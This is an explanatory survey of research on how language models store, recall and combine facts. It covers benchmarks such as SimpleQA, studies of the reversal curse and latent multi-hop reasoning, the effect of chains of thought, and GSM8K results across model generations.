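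Comparing Falcon with Falcon-Instruct, the same model further trained to follow instructions, shows the effect of post-training more directly. On general-knowledge questions about the more common kinds of attribute, this training cut the 40-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 34.1% to 15.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 14.4% to 12.8%. The model had mainly become more cautious, although accuracy alone would suggest that it had forgotten something.

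Refusals also affect GPT-4's results on rare facts. Its accuracy fell from 40.3% on the most popular group of subjects to 19.0% on the least popular, but its wrong answers also fell, from 23.3% to 15.9%, because it declined 65% of the questions rather than 36%. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time about popular subjects and 54% of the time about obscure ones. Llama 2, by contrast, gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones on obscure subjects than on popular ones.

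Some facts about famous subjects are rarely mentioned. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) therefore counted how often Wikipedia gives a certain kind of information about a subject, such as where a novelist studied. They asked ten models 14,837 questions. When the count was above 1,000, even a model with 770 million parameters answered up to 80% correctly. Larger models had the greatest advantage on less common facts, although they too did much worse on these than on common ones. When asked where the novelist Ellen Litman studied, for example, GPT-3.5 answered Stanford University instead of the University of Pittsburgh. Models often did well on common facts about obscure subjects, so how often a fact appears in the training data seems to matter more than how famous its subject is.

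By 2024, the older tests had become too easy for the best models, so OpenAI created SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of that year, each answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. *HalluLens* (2025), a review of tests for invented answers, notes that models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

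SimpleQA's question writers deliberately looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so those low scores do not mean that models had become worse since TriviaQA. A different model with as much knowledge would probably do better on these questions, because its gaps would be in different places. Part of any improvement over GPT-4 on SimpleQA therefore comes from how OpenAI chose the questions.

SimpleQA also has a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions only. A model with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones out of 100 scores 40 on both, so its combined score is 40. A model with 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 unattempted scores 40 and 80, for a combined score of 53. It gains the extra 13 points by not attempting questions that it would probably have got wrong.

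SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) corrected it and filtered it down to 1,000 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test whose answers must all appear in Wikipedia. Almost every large model since GPT-3 has probably trained on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer on that test is less likely to mean that the model never saw the fact.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests knowledge in many fields and penalises wrong answers. At its launch in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (set to high reasoning effort) had the highest accuracy, both at 39%. The "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (81% of the remaining 61%) and declined or only partly answered about 12%. Grok 4 answered about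 39% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 22%.

The benchmark's main index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. GPT-5 scored about −10 and Grok 4 close to zero, and only three frontier models scored above zero. Two of the most knowledgeable models of late 2025 thus gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones on a hard test without search, though these results predate the leading models of late 2026.

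### Facts that a model has stored but does not give

Some of those wrong answers concern facts the model has stored. In experiments with invented people, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could store the facts but still fail to answer questions about them. Training on several wordings enabled the model to answer. Rare facts are at a disadvantage because a fact that appears only twice in the training text can have at most two wordings.

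The order in which a text presents a fact also affects whether a model can recall it. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when the question gives B and asks for A, a pattern they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there, even though these seem like the same fact to a person.

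In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles, collecting eight responses to every question.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the text of the article up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a direct question about the missing part. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were correct. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. The model had to get more than half of its responses right on each of the four questions.

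The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them without a chain of thought. Most of their failures on this test therefore came from recall rather than storage.

Rarity also reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. Earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues, had tested only whether models answered correctly, so they could not tell whether a model had failed to store a fact or failed to recall it.

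In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% of all facts when models answered without a chain of thought. Some of that increase is expected, because a fact can count as a recall failure only if the model has stored it. The results still suggest that the larger models improved more at storing facts than at recalling them.

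All but one of the 13 models had more trouble with reversed questions, so neither size nor newer training had removed the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice questions the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did slightly better in reverse. A model that can pick Oasis from a list when given the club's name must have stored some connection in that direction, though it has trouble producing "Oasis" without the list.

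This study's definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than other definitions might. A model counts as storing a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it answers all four questions, two of which are reversed. A model that answered every direct question but no reversed ones would be scored as recalling nothing. The article text may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The definitions are less likely to explain the effect of popularity, since they are the same for both groups of pages.

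The results also cover only Wikipedia, which developers often include in training and where even a rarely viewed page is easy to find. They do not show that GPT-5 has stored 95% of facts as obscure as the Tarn Lane bridge's opening year.

### What a chain of thought recovers

Newer models often write a long chain of thought before they answer, which developers call thinking. Thinking is obviously useful in mathematics, but it also helps with questions that have no steps to work through, such as when a bridge opened.

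In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking reduced the strongest models' recall failures from 26–34% of facts to 11–12%. Models with built-in thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. If thinking mainly helped models guess, these two recovery rates should have been closer.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts from unpopular pages by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for popular pages. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

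In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how this works. They used three models with a thinking mode that users can switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model had the same parameters, and therefore the same stored facts, with thinking on or off. The models answered questions from SimpleQA Verified and from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates.

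The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. With up to 100 attempts, it shows whether a model can produce the answer at all. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests and nearly doubled it in some cases. A model can have a high pass@100 without recalling facts reliably, because a hundred different guesses at the year a twentieth-century bridge opened would include the right one. But thinking also improved the models' accuracy on a single attempt.

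Thinking does not seem to help mainly by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one hop, and thinking helped no more on the complex questions than on the simple ones, though this comparison is imprecise because there were few complex questions.

Gekhman and colleagues found two other explanations. One is that writing more tokens gives a transformer more computation before it answers, because it does a fixed amount of processing for each token. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

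The model might have performed better in thinking mode just because its training favoured that mode. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues compared inserting the sentence once with repeating it, and repeating it worked better. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of repetition peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real thinking.

Most of the remaining improvement seems to come from recalling related facts. For the Tarn Lane bridge, these might be the river it crosses and the council that paid for it. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought and removed any that gave away the answer. They then asked the question again with the remaining facts in the prompt and thinking switched off. This short list of facts recovered most of the improvement in pass@k.

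Some of the related facts are false, because the model produces them from the same imperfect memory. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact with a search-enabled model and found that chains of thought containing false facts were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Prioritizing attempts without false facts improved accuracy. But a system that can look up all the intermediate facts could often look up the answer itself.

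Weaker models gained more from thinking, and Qwen3-32B, the least accurate of the three, gained the most. This suggests that more capable models can recall more of their stored facts without thinking, but the conclusion is tentative because it is based on only three models.

Models do not necessarily make the best use of thinking when recalling facts, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Telling the models to think step by step improved their recall, although such models do not need that instruction for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions also improved recall. Developers have mostly used this kind of training for tasks such as mathematics and programming, so it may be possible to improve recall further without adding any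 facts to the model.

### Test questions in the training data

Newer models could also score higher because their training data included the test questions. Quiz questions circulate on the web with their answers. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that GPT-3's pretraining data contained most of the TriviaQA test questions and answers. That would be consistent with GPT-3 beating T5 by almost 11 points on TriviaQA but losing to it by almost 7 on Natural Questions.

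If a test question has been copied into the training text, which is called contamination, a model that answers it correctly is still recalling something. But recalling a fact in exactly the form the tester asks for is much easier than recalling a detail from the middle of a county register. Contamination can also look like an effect of size, because larger models memorise more of their training text.

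To check GPT-3 for this problem, Brown and colleagues flagged a TriviaQA question if any ten consecutive words of it also appeared in the training text. The check flagged 1,390 of 7,993 questions, and GPT-3 scored 70.8% on those and 71.3% on the rest. On Natural Questions it scored 32.7% on the flagged questions and 29.8% on the others, but only 52 questions were flagged, so the difference is one or two answers. Copied wording therefore doesn't explain GPT-3's scores. The check would have missed a quiz site that phrased the same question differently.

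Contamination may also have raised later scores on public tests. SimpleQA has been available since 2024, and SimpleQA Verified reuses its questions, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen both. Contamination is less likely to explain the results of Calderon and colleagues, who generated new questions from Wikipedia text. The models had almost certainly seen the articles, as the researchers intended, but not those questions. Contamination also cannot easily explain the gains from thinking, because Gekhman and colleagues tested each model with and without thinking on the same questions.

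## Combining stored facts without writing out the steps

A model can recall two facts and still fail to combine them. For example, the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" combines the facts that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. To answer "radon" without first writing down 86, a model needs latent multi-hop reasoning, because it must link the two facts through a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

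The difficulty arises partly because a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each working on the output of the one below. To answer immediately, the model has to find 86 in one layer and then look up element 86 in a higher one. If it finds 86 too late, or can only look up elements in its lower layers, it reaches the top of the stack without an answer. A model that writes "86" first avoids this problem because it can read the number back in at the bottom of the stack.

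### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022) measured this failure in the GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They took the questions for which a model answered both single-fact questions correctly, and defined the compositionality gap as the share of those that it got wrong when it had to combine the facts. If a model has both facts for 80 questions out of 100 and combines them correctly for 48, it fails on the other 32, so the gap is 32/80, or 40%. Excluding the 20 questions with a missing fact separates failures to combine facts from failures to recall them.

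Larger GPT-3 models answered more single-fact questions correctly, but the gap, meaning the share of combined questions a model gets wrong even though it has both facts, did not shrink. Their scores on combined questions could still rise because they recalled more facts. For example, if a smaller model has both facts for 40 of 100 questions and combines them correctly for 24, its gap is 40%. A larger model that has both facts for 80 questions and combines them correctly for 48 gets twice as many combined answers right with the same 40% gap.

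Press and colleagues proposed a prompting method called self-ask as a remedy. Worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write a follow-up question, such as how old Tesla was when he died, and to answer it before the main question. This turns one two-hop question into two questions of direct recall. Self-ask helps the user, but it does not improve the model's latent reasoning, because the model writes out the intermediate step instead.

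*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms that the gap persists in later models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks. Some of these tasks, like giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, have little to do with obscure knowledge.

### Looking for each hop inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of each hop inside three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here the first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second from him to his mother.

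To look for the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the model's internal state moved towards the name Stevie Wonder. They treated a middle layer as if it were the last one, converted its output into next-token probabilities, and read off the probability of the name's first token. In another test, they kept the song and changed the relation, for example from "a plagiarist of" to "the singer of".

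To test the second hop, the researchers slightly adjusted the model's internal state to strengthen the signal for Stevie Wonder. If the model was using that signal to find his mother, its predictions should have moved closer to those it makes for the direct prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows results for the best layer of each model, and chance would give 50% in every case.

| LLaMA-2 size | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop |
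|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The larger models were better at working out who the singer was, but no better at using that to find his mother. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why the compositionality gap does not shrink as models grow.

The models could make the second hop, but how often they did so varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of facts involved. When the prompt described a country by its national anthem and the model had to name the country's president, evidence of the second hop appeared in 82–89% of cases at every model size. The method tests for only one route to the answer, one layer at a time, so it may underestimate what the models can do. It does not measure how often they answer correctly.

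### Right answers without any combining

A model can also answer correctly without combining the facts. For example, it might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many documents, and a model could answer from that association alone, without recalling that she was born in 1984. It might not even need her name, since the United States is a good guess for many questions that ask for a country. The Tarn Lane example has the same weakness if a newspaper describes Ellen Marsh cutting the ribbon.

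Researchers call these routes shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that shortcuts were possible on 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). Shortcuts make it harder to compare generations of models, because a newer model trained on more text has had more chances to pick up such associations.

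To exclude shortcuts, the researchers needed questions whose subject and answer had never appeared together in training. Most developers don't publish their training text, so they searched six public collections with about 4.8 billion different documents. They kept a question only if no document mentioned both its subject and its answer, and they left out answers that a model could guess without the subject. For some types of question, a further check with Google Search gave similar results. The researchers tested 41 models on the final dataset, SOCRATES, which has 7,232 questions.

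The score is the share of correct combined answers among questions for which a model has both facts, or 100% minus the compositionality gap. The best models scored over 80% when the link between the facts was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. The best models scored only about 5–6% when the link was a year, as in naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

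Success with countries is good evidence that these models can combine facts latently, but it comes from a small part of the dataset. By the published counts, only 166 questions have a country as the link, while 6,975 have a year. An average over the whole dataset would mostly reflect performance on years, and the same model would look far more capable on a dataset with more countries. The mayor question about the Tarn Lane bridge is in the difficult group because its link is a year, 1962.

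Yang and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at combining facts without writing out the steps. When the same models could write them out, size helped much more and the type of link between the facts mattered much less.

### Combining invented facts

Even a search of billions of documents can miss something in a model's training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models facts invented for the experiment. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional characters. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

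There were 693 such sets, with 30 wordings of every question and answer. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to combine such facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a random city from the other answers.

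The order in which the models stored the facts does not fully explain their failure. A model might fail if it stored Hay's birthplace in a lower layer than Russ's marriage. But if that were the only obstacle, about half the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, giving an accuracy of around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, but the model still failed. It also failed when extra training rewarded it for representing the spouse internally at the right moment.

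The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that a character called Kevin likes the programming language Python best, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. It had learned about Kevin in the experiment and about Python's creator in pretraining, so it was very unlikely to have seen the two facts together. This is probably the clearest demonstration that latent two-hop reasoning exists.

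It is less clear whether the failures with two invented facts extend to ordinary knowledge, because a model normally learns facts from varied documents during pretraining, not from a short round of training on questions and answers at the end. Balesni and colleagues warn that such artificial conditions can make a model look less capable than it is, just as shortcuts can make it look more capable.

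### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

In January 2026, a researcher compared several generations of models on a new test that includes questions like the one about Tesla. The test combines real facts that models learn in pretraining in ways that are unlikely to appear in any document.

Each question starts with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an atomic number, someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The number gives the position of an item in a list, such as the chemical elements, the US states in the order they joined the union, or the winners of an award by year. Questions can also have more hops. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union equals the poet Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

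The researcher tried to rule out guessing by making sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The test also leaves out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear so often in text that a model can treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, as a check on the facts themselves, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing.

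These are the results when the models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, without filler | Three hops | Three hops, without filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | not given | 3.9% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 46% | 34% | 18% |

Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on two-hop questions rose about sixfold. On three-hop questions, GPT-4 scored 3.9%, no better than a model might score by always guessing the same answer, while Gemini 3 Pro got a third right. Some of the rise may come from better recall, because these figures include questions for which a model lacks some of the facts. But most of the facts are well known, so missing facts are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

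Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4, so a newer model is not always better at this, even when it is better at most other things. Anthropic has not published the models' sizes or much about their training, so we can't say why Opus 4.5 did worse.

Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a two-hop set limited to facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4 scored 52% instead of 31%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% instead of 60%. The researcher tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is unusually good at recalling award winners, which that set did not include.

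Filler tokens have no useful content and are placed after the question. In this test they were the numbers from 1 to 300. Adding them nearly doubled accuracy for Opus 4 on two-hop questions and for Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Gekhman and colleagues got a similar gain from repeating "Let me think."

Reasoning with filler is still latent. Every number in the filler is fixed in advance, so the model cannot use it to write down an intermediate answer, such as 86, and read it back in. Filler lets the model do more work in each layer, but the model still has to fit all the hops into the same number of layers.

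That may be relevant to the four-hop results, where every model was at or near chance. One four-hop question asks for the element whose atomic number is the day of the month on which a certain Nobel laureate was born, and identifies the laureate through the atomic number of magnesium. If each hop after the first worked 60% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro would get 60% of two-hop questions right, 36% of three-hop questions and 22% of four-hop questions. The first two figures are close to the actual results, but the third is much too high. Running out of layers would produce a drop like this, though nobody has shown that it is the reason.

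Gemini 3 Pro's results are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The researcher wrote the start of the model's reply to make it answer immediately, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The service used to reach the model might sometimes have failed to return reasoning that took place, and the researcher put the chance that this greatly inflated the results at slightly under 10%. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions are some evidence against hidden reasoning, which should have made them much higher.

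In January 2023, Leo Gao suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and he posted two questions about it on the prediction site Manifold. The easier one was whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). The same models, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each got this right in all 128 attempts.

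The harder problem was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death (76) plus the number of faces on a cube (6), which is lead (82). Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

On larger sets of similar questions, models did much worse when they had to use a sum to look up another fact. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of sums of two recalled numbers right, but only 36% when it had to turn the sum into the name of an element. Opus 4.5 fell from 86% to 7%. A model can look up the two numbers in a sum at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the total. So current models are good at using several facts at once, but much worse when one lookup depends on the result of another.

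### Why having both facts is not enough

Researchers have also trained small models from scratch to find out why dependent lookups are so hard. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on 40,000 facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, plus 273,600 two-hop examples that used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% never appeared in a combination.

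After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was practised, even if the first was not. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, although the model could recall that fact when asked directly.

When a model trains on the statement that element 86 is radon, its lower layers learn to go from "element 86" to radon, and its upper layers only need to pass the result on to the output. In the Tesla question, the lower layers have to find the age, so an upper layer has to find the element. But the upper layers never learned to do that for a fact the model had seen only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues found support for this explanation in the model's internal calculations. For single facts, the layers above the fifth did little more than apply a fixed linear conversion, while for two-hop questions the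 upper layers had to do something more complicated.

This could also explain why forcing the order of storage did not help in the experiment by Balesni and colleagues. Training the higher layers on Hay's birthplace with questions that contain the name Hay does not necessarily teach them to find it when the name is only an intermediate result.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the architecture. In a looped model, the input goes through the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up any fact that the first pass can. With four layers used twice, accuracy on questions with an unpractised second fact rose to 97% if the first fact was practised and 84% if it was not. On ordinary-language questions made from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. This suggests that the design of standard transformers is part of the problem. However, the experiments used very small models, and looping has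 not yet been shown to work in a model trained on ordinary text at full scale.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the training text instead. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies by giving each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy, so they could ask a model when someone's friend was born. With only biographies in the training text, GPT-2-style models correctly answered up to 97% of the single-fact questions but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. Increasing model size from 124 to 774 million parameters made no difference.

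They then added combined statements about some of the people to the pretraining text, in nine different mixtures. After training on two-hop questions about three quarters of these people, the best model answered 76% of the questions about the remaining quarter correctly. For people who had never appeared in a combined statement, accuracy stayed at 1–2% with every mixture. Statements that named the friend did not help by themselves, because the model had to see text that left out the friend's name, as the test questions did.

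Even the 76% may not reflect reasoning, because the pretraining text contained combined statements about those people. The model may have stored the connection between a person and their friend's birthday as one more fact. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the models probably learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

Gemini 3 Pro gets most two-hop questions like the one about Tesla right, although by these results it should do very badly, since hardly anyone writes about elements whose atomic numbers match people's ages at death. A likely reason is that ordinary text gives a model a lot of indirect practice. Writers constantly refer to well-known things by description, and to predict what comes next, a model must often work out which thing is meant and then recall something about it. The success with Kevin and Python also fits this explanation,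 because the second fact was familiar. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents could replace the combined statements in their experiment.

If this kind of practice is what matters, rare facts are at a disadvantage. When a fact appears in only two documents, such as who was mayor of a small town in 1962, a model gets almost no practice in reaching it indirectly. The model might recall the name when asked and still be unable to use it as the second hop. None of these experiments tests this directly with real rare facts, and the January 2026 test uses mostly well-known ones.

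Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that a model does not always find the link before the answer, contrary to what the explanations so far assume. To see which names in the chain a model had already found at a certain layer, they inserted its internal state from that layer into a different prompt and read what the model then wrote. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops.

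The names appeared in the expected order on two-hop questions, but the order sometimes reversed on longer ones. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question first became readable at about layer 4 on average, before the first link, which appeared between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers recall many possibly relevant things at once, guided by the whole question, and that its higher layers select one. When a model had all the single facts but answered wrongly, names from later in the chain were harder to find in the lower layers.

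Their counts also give a compositionality gap for each length of question:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Llama 3 8B got 41% of the four-hop questions right when it had all the facts, even though far stronger models are near chance on four hops in the January 2026 test. Shortcuts are the most likely reason, since Liu and colleagues used an existing dataset without removing questions whose subject and answer appear together in text. A model taking a shortcut would also find the answer before any of the links. The reversed order may therefore reflect guessing more than reasoning, and Liu and colleagues describe the early recall as something like intuition.

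### Combining without recalling

Apart from a few comparisons, these tests require the model to recall the facts as well as combine them. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's work on storage, removes the need for recall by putting the facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and included standard transformers and several alternative designs.

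The two-hop test is seven short sentences long. The first three give the birth years of three people. The next three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Since the prompt contains all the facts needed, the test doesn't depend on what the model has stored.

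Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. When the prompt stated the birth year outright and had no unrelated text, every model found it at least 99% of the time, so the models could find a fact in the prompt but could not reliably follow a single link to it. Difficulty retrieving facts from the parameters therefore does not fully explain why models fail to combine stored facts.

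These models had been through pretraining only. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because a model may find it hard to acquire the skill later. Finished commercial models do far better on tests of this kind. The January 2026 experiments also tested Opus 4.5 with tables listing every fact it might need. It still had to answer immediately, but when the prompt repeated the question and the tables, it got all the two-hop and three-hop questions right and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. Without the tables it did worse than Opus 4, which scored only 31% on two-hop questions. Opus 4.5 can therefore follow a chain of links without writing anything down, and most of its difficulty comes from having to recall each link from memory.

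## Multi-step reasoning with the steps written out

Writing out the steps splits one hard combined task into several easier ones. In the question about Tesla, for example, once a model has written that he died at 86, it needs only direct recall to name element 86.

The same applies to calculations. Suppose Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20. Once a model has written down 5 for the second period, it only has to add 4 and 5. Wei and colleagues gave this problem to LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It correctly answered 9 when it wrote out a chain of thought. When it could write only an equation, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, using minutes in place of points and also getting the arithmetic wrong.

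On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, a chain of thought raised LaMDA's accuracy from 6.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy stayed at about 6% when the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, and also when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the model benefited from writing useful intermediate results before answering, and extra computation alone didn't help. Gekhman and colleagues found that newer models do gain from meaningless filler, but they gain more from real steps.

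### How errors multiply

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Raising the accuracy of each step from 95% to 99% therefore raises the success rate on a ten-step problem from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰).

The formula is only an approximation, because real steps differ in difficulty and one misunderstanding can spoil several of them. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) provides some support for it. The paper compared models' accuracy on single arithmetic steps with their accuracy on whole GSM8K problems, and a power law fitted the relationship better than a straight line. Most of the problems need only two to four steps, so the result is weaker evidence about long chains.

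### Grade-school mathematics from GPT-3 to GPT-4

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set.

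In 2021, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained on the set's practice problems solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it didn't. The researchers extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80%. They called this extrapolation naive, and GPT-4 passed 80% less than two years later.

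Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, tested OpenAI's successive models under the same settings:

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12.1% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 59.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (GPT-3.5) | 78.2% |
| GPT-4 | 92.1% |

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 35 points higher than GPT-3.5. Under equal settings, GPT-4 led text-davinci-003 by 33 points and gpt-3.5-turbo by 14, so most of the rise since GPT-3 had happened before GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's remaining lead may come from the GSM8K practice problems in its pretraining data.

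GPT-2 is older than the test, but a GPT-3-family model of similar size, with about 1.3 billion parameters, gives an idea of how it would have done. Wei and colleagues found that the GPT-3-family model solved 2.4% of the problems without written steps and 0.5% with them.

Models also became better at solving these problems without written steps. The largest GPT-3-family model tested by Wei and colleagues scored 15.6% this way. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 58.8% without written steps and 95.8% with them, according to *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). The written steps can be very short. In *Chain of Draft* (2025), GPT-4o scored 95.4% with about 205 tokens of reasoning and 91.1% with 44 tokens of terse notes.

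### Small models can now benefit too

In 2022, Wei and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. The table compares some of their GSM8K results with those from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which tested newer models two years later.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
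| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.9% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 18.5% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 2 | 7 billion | 20.7% | 87.9% |

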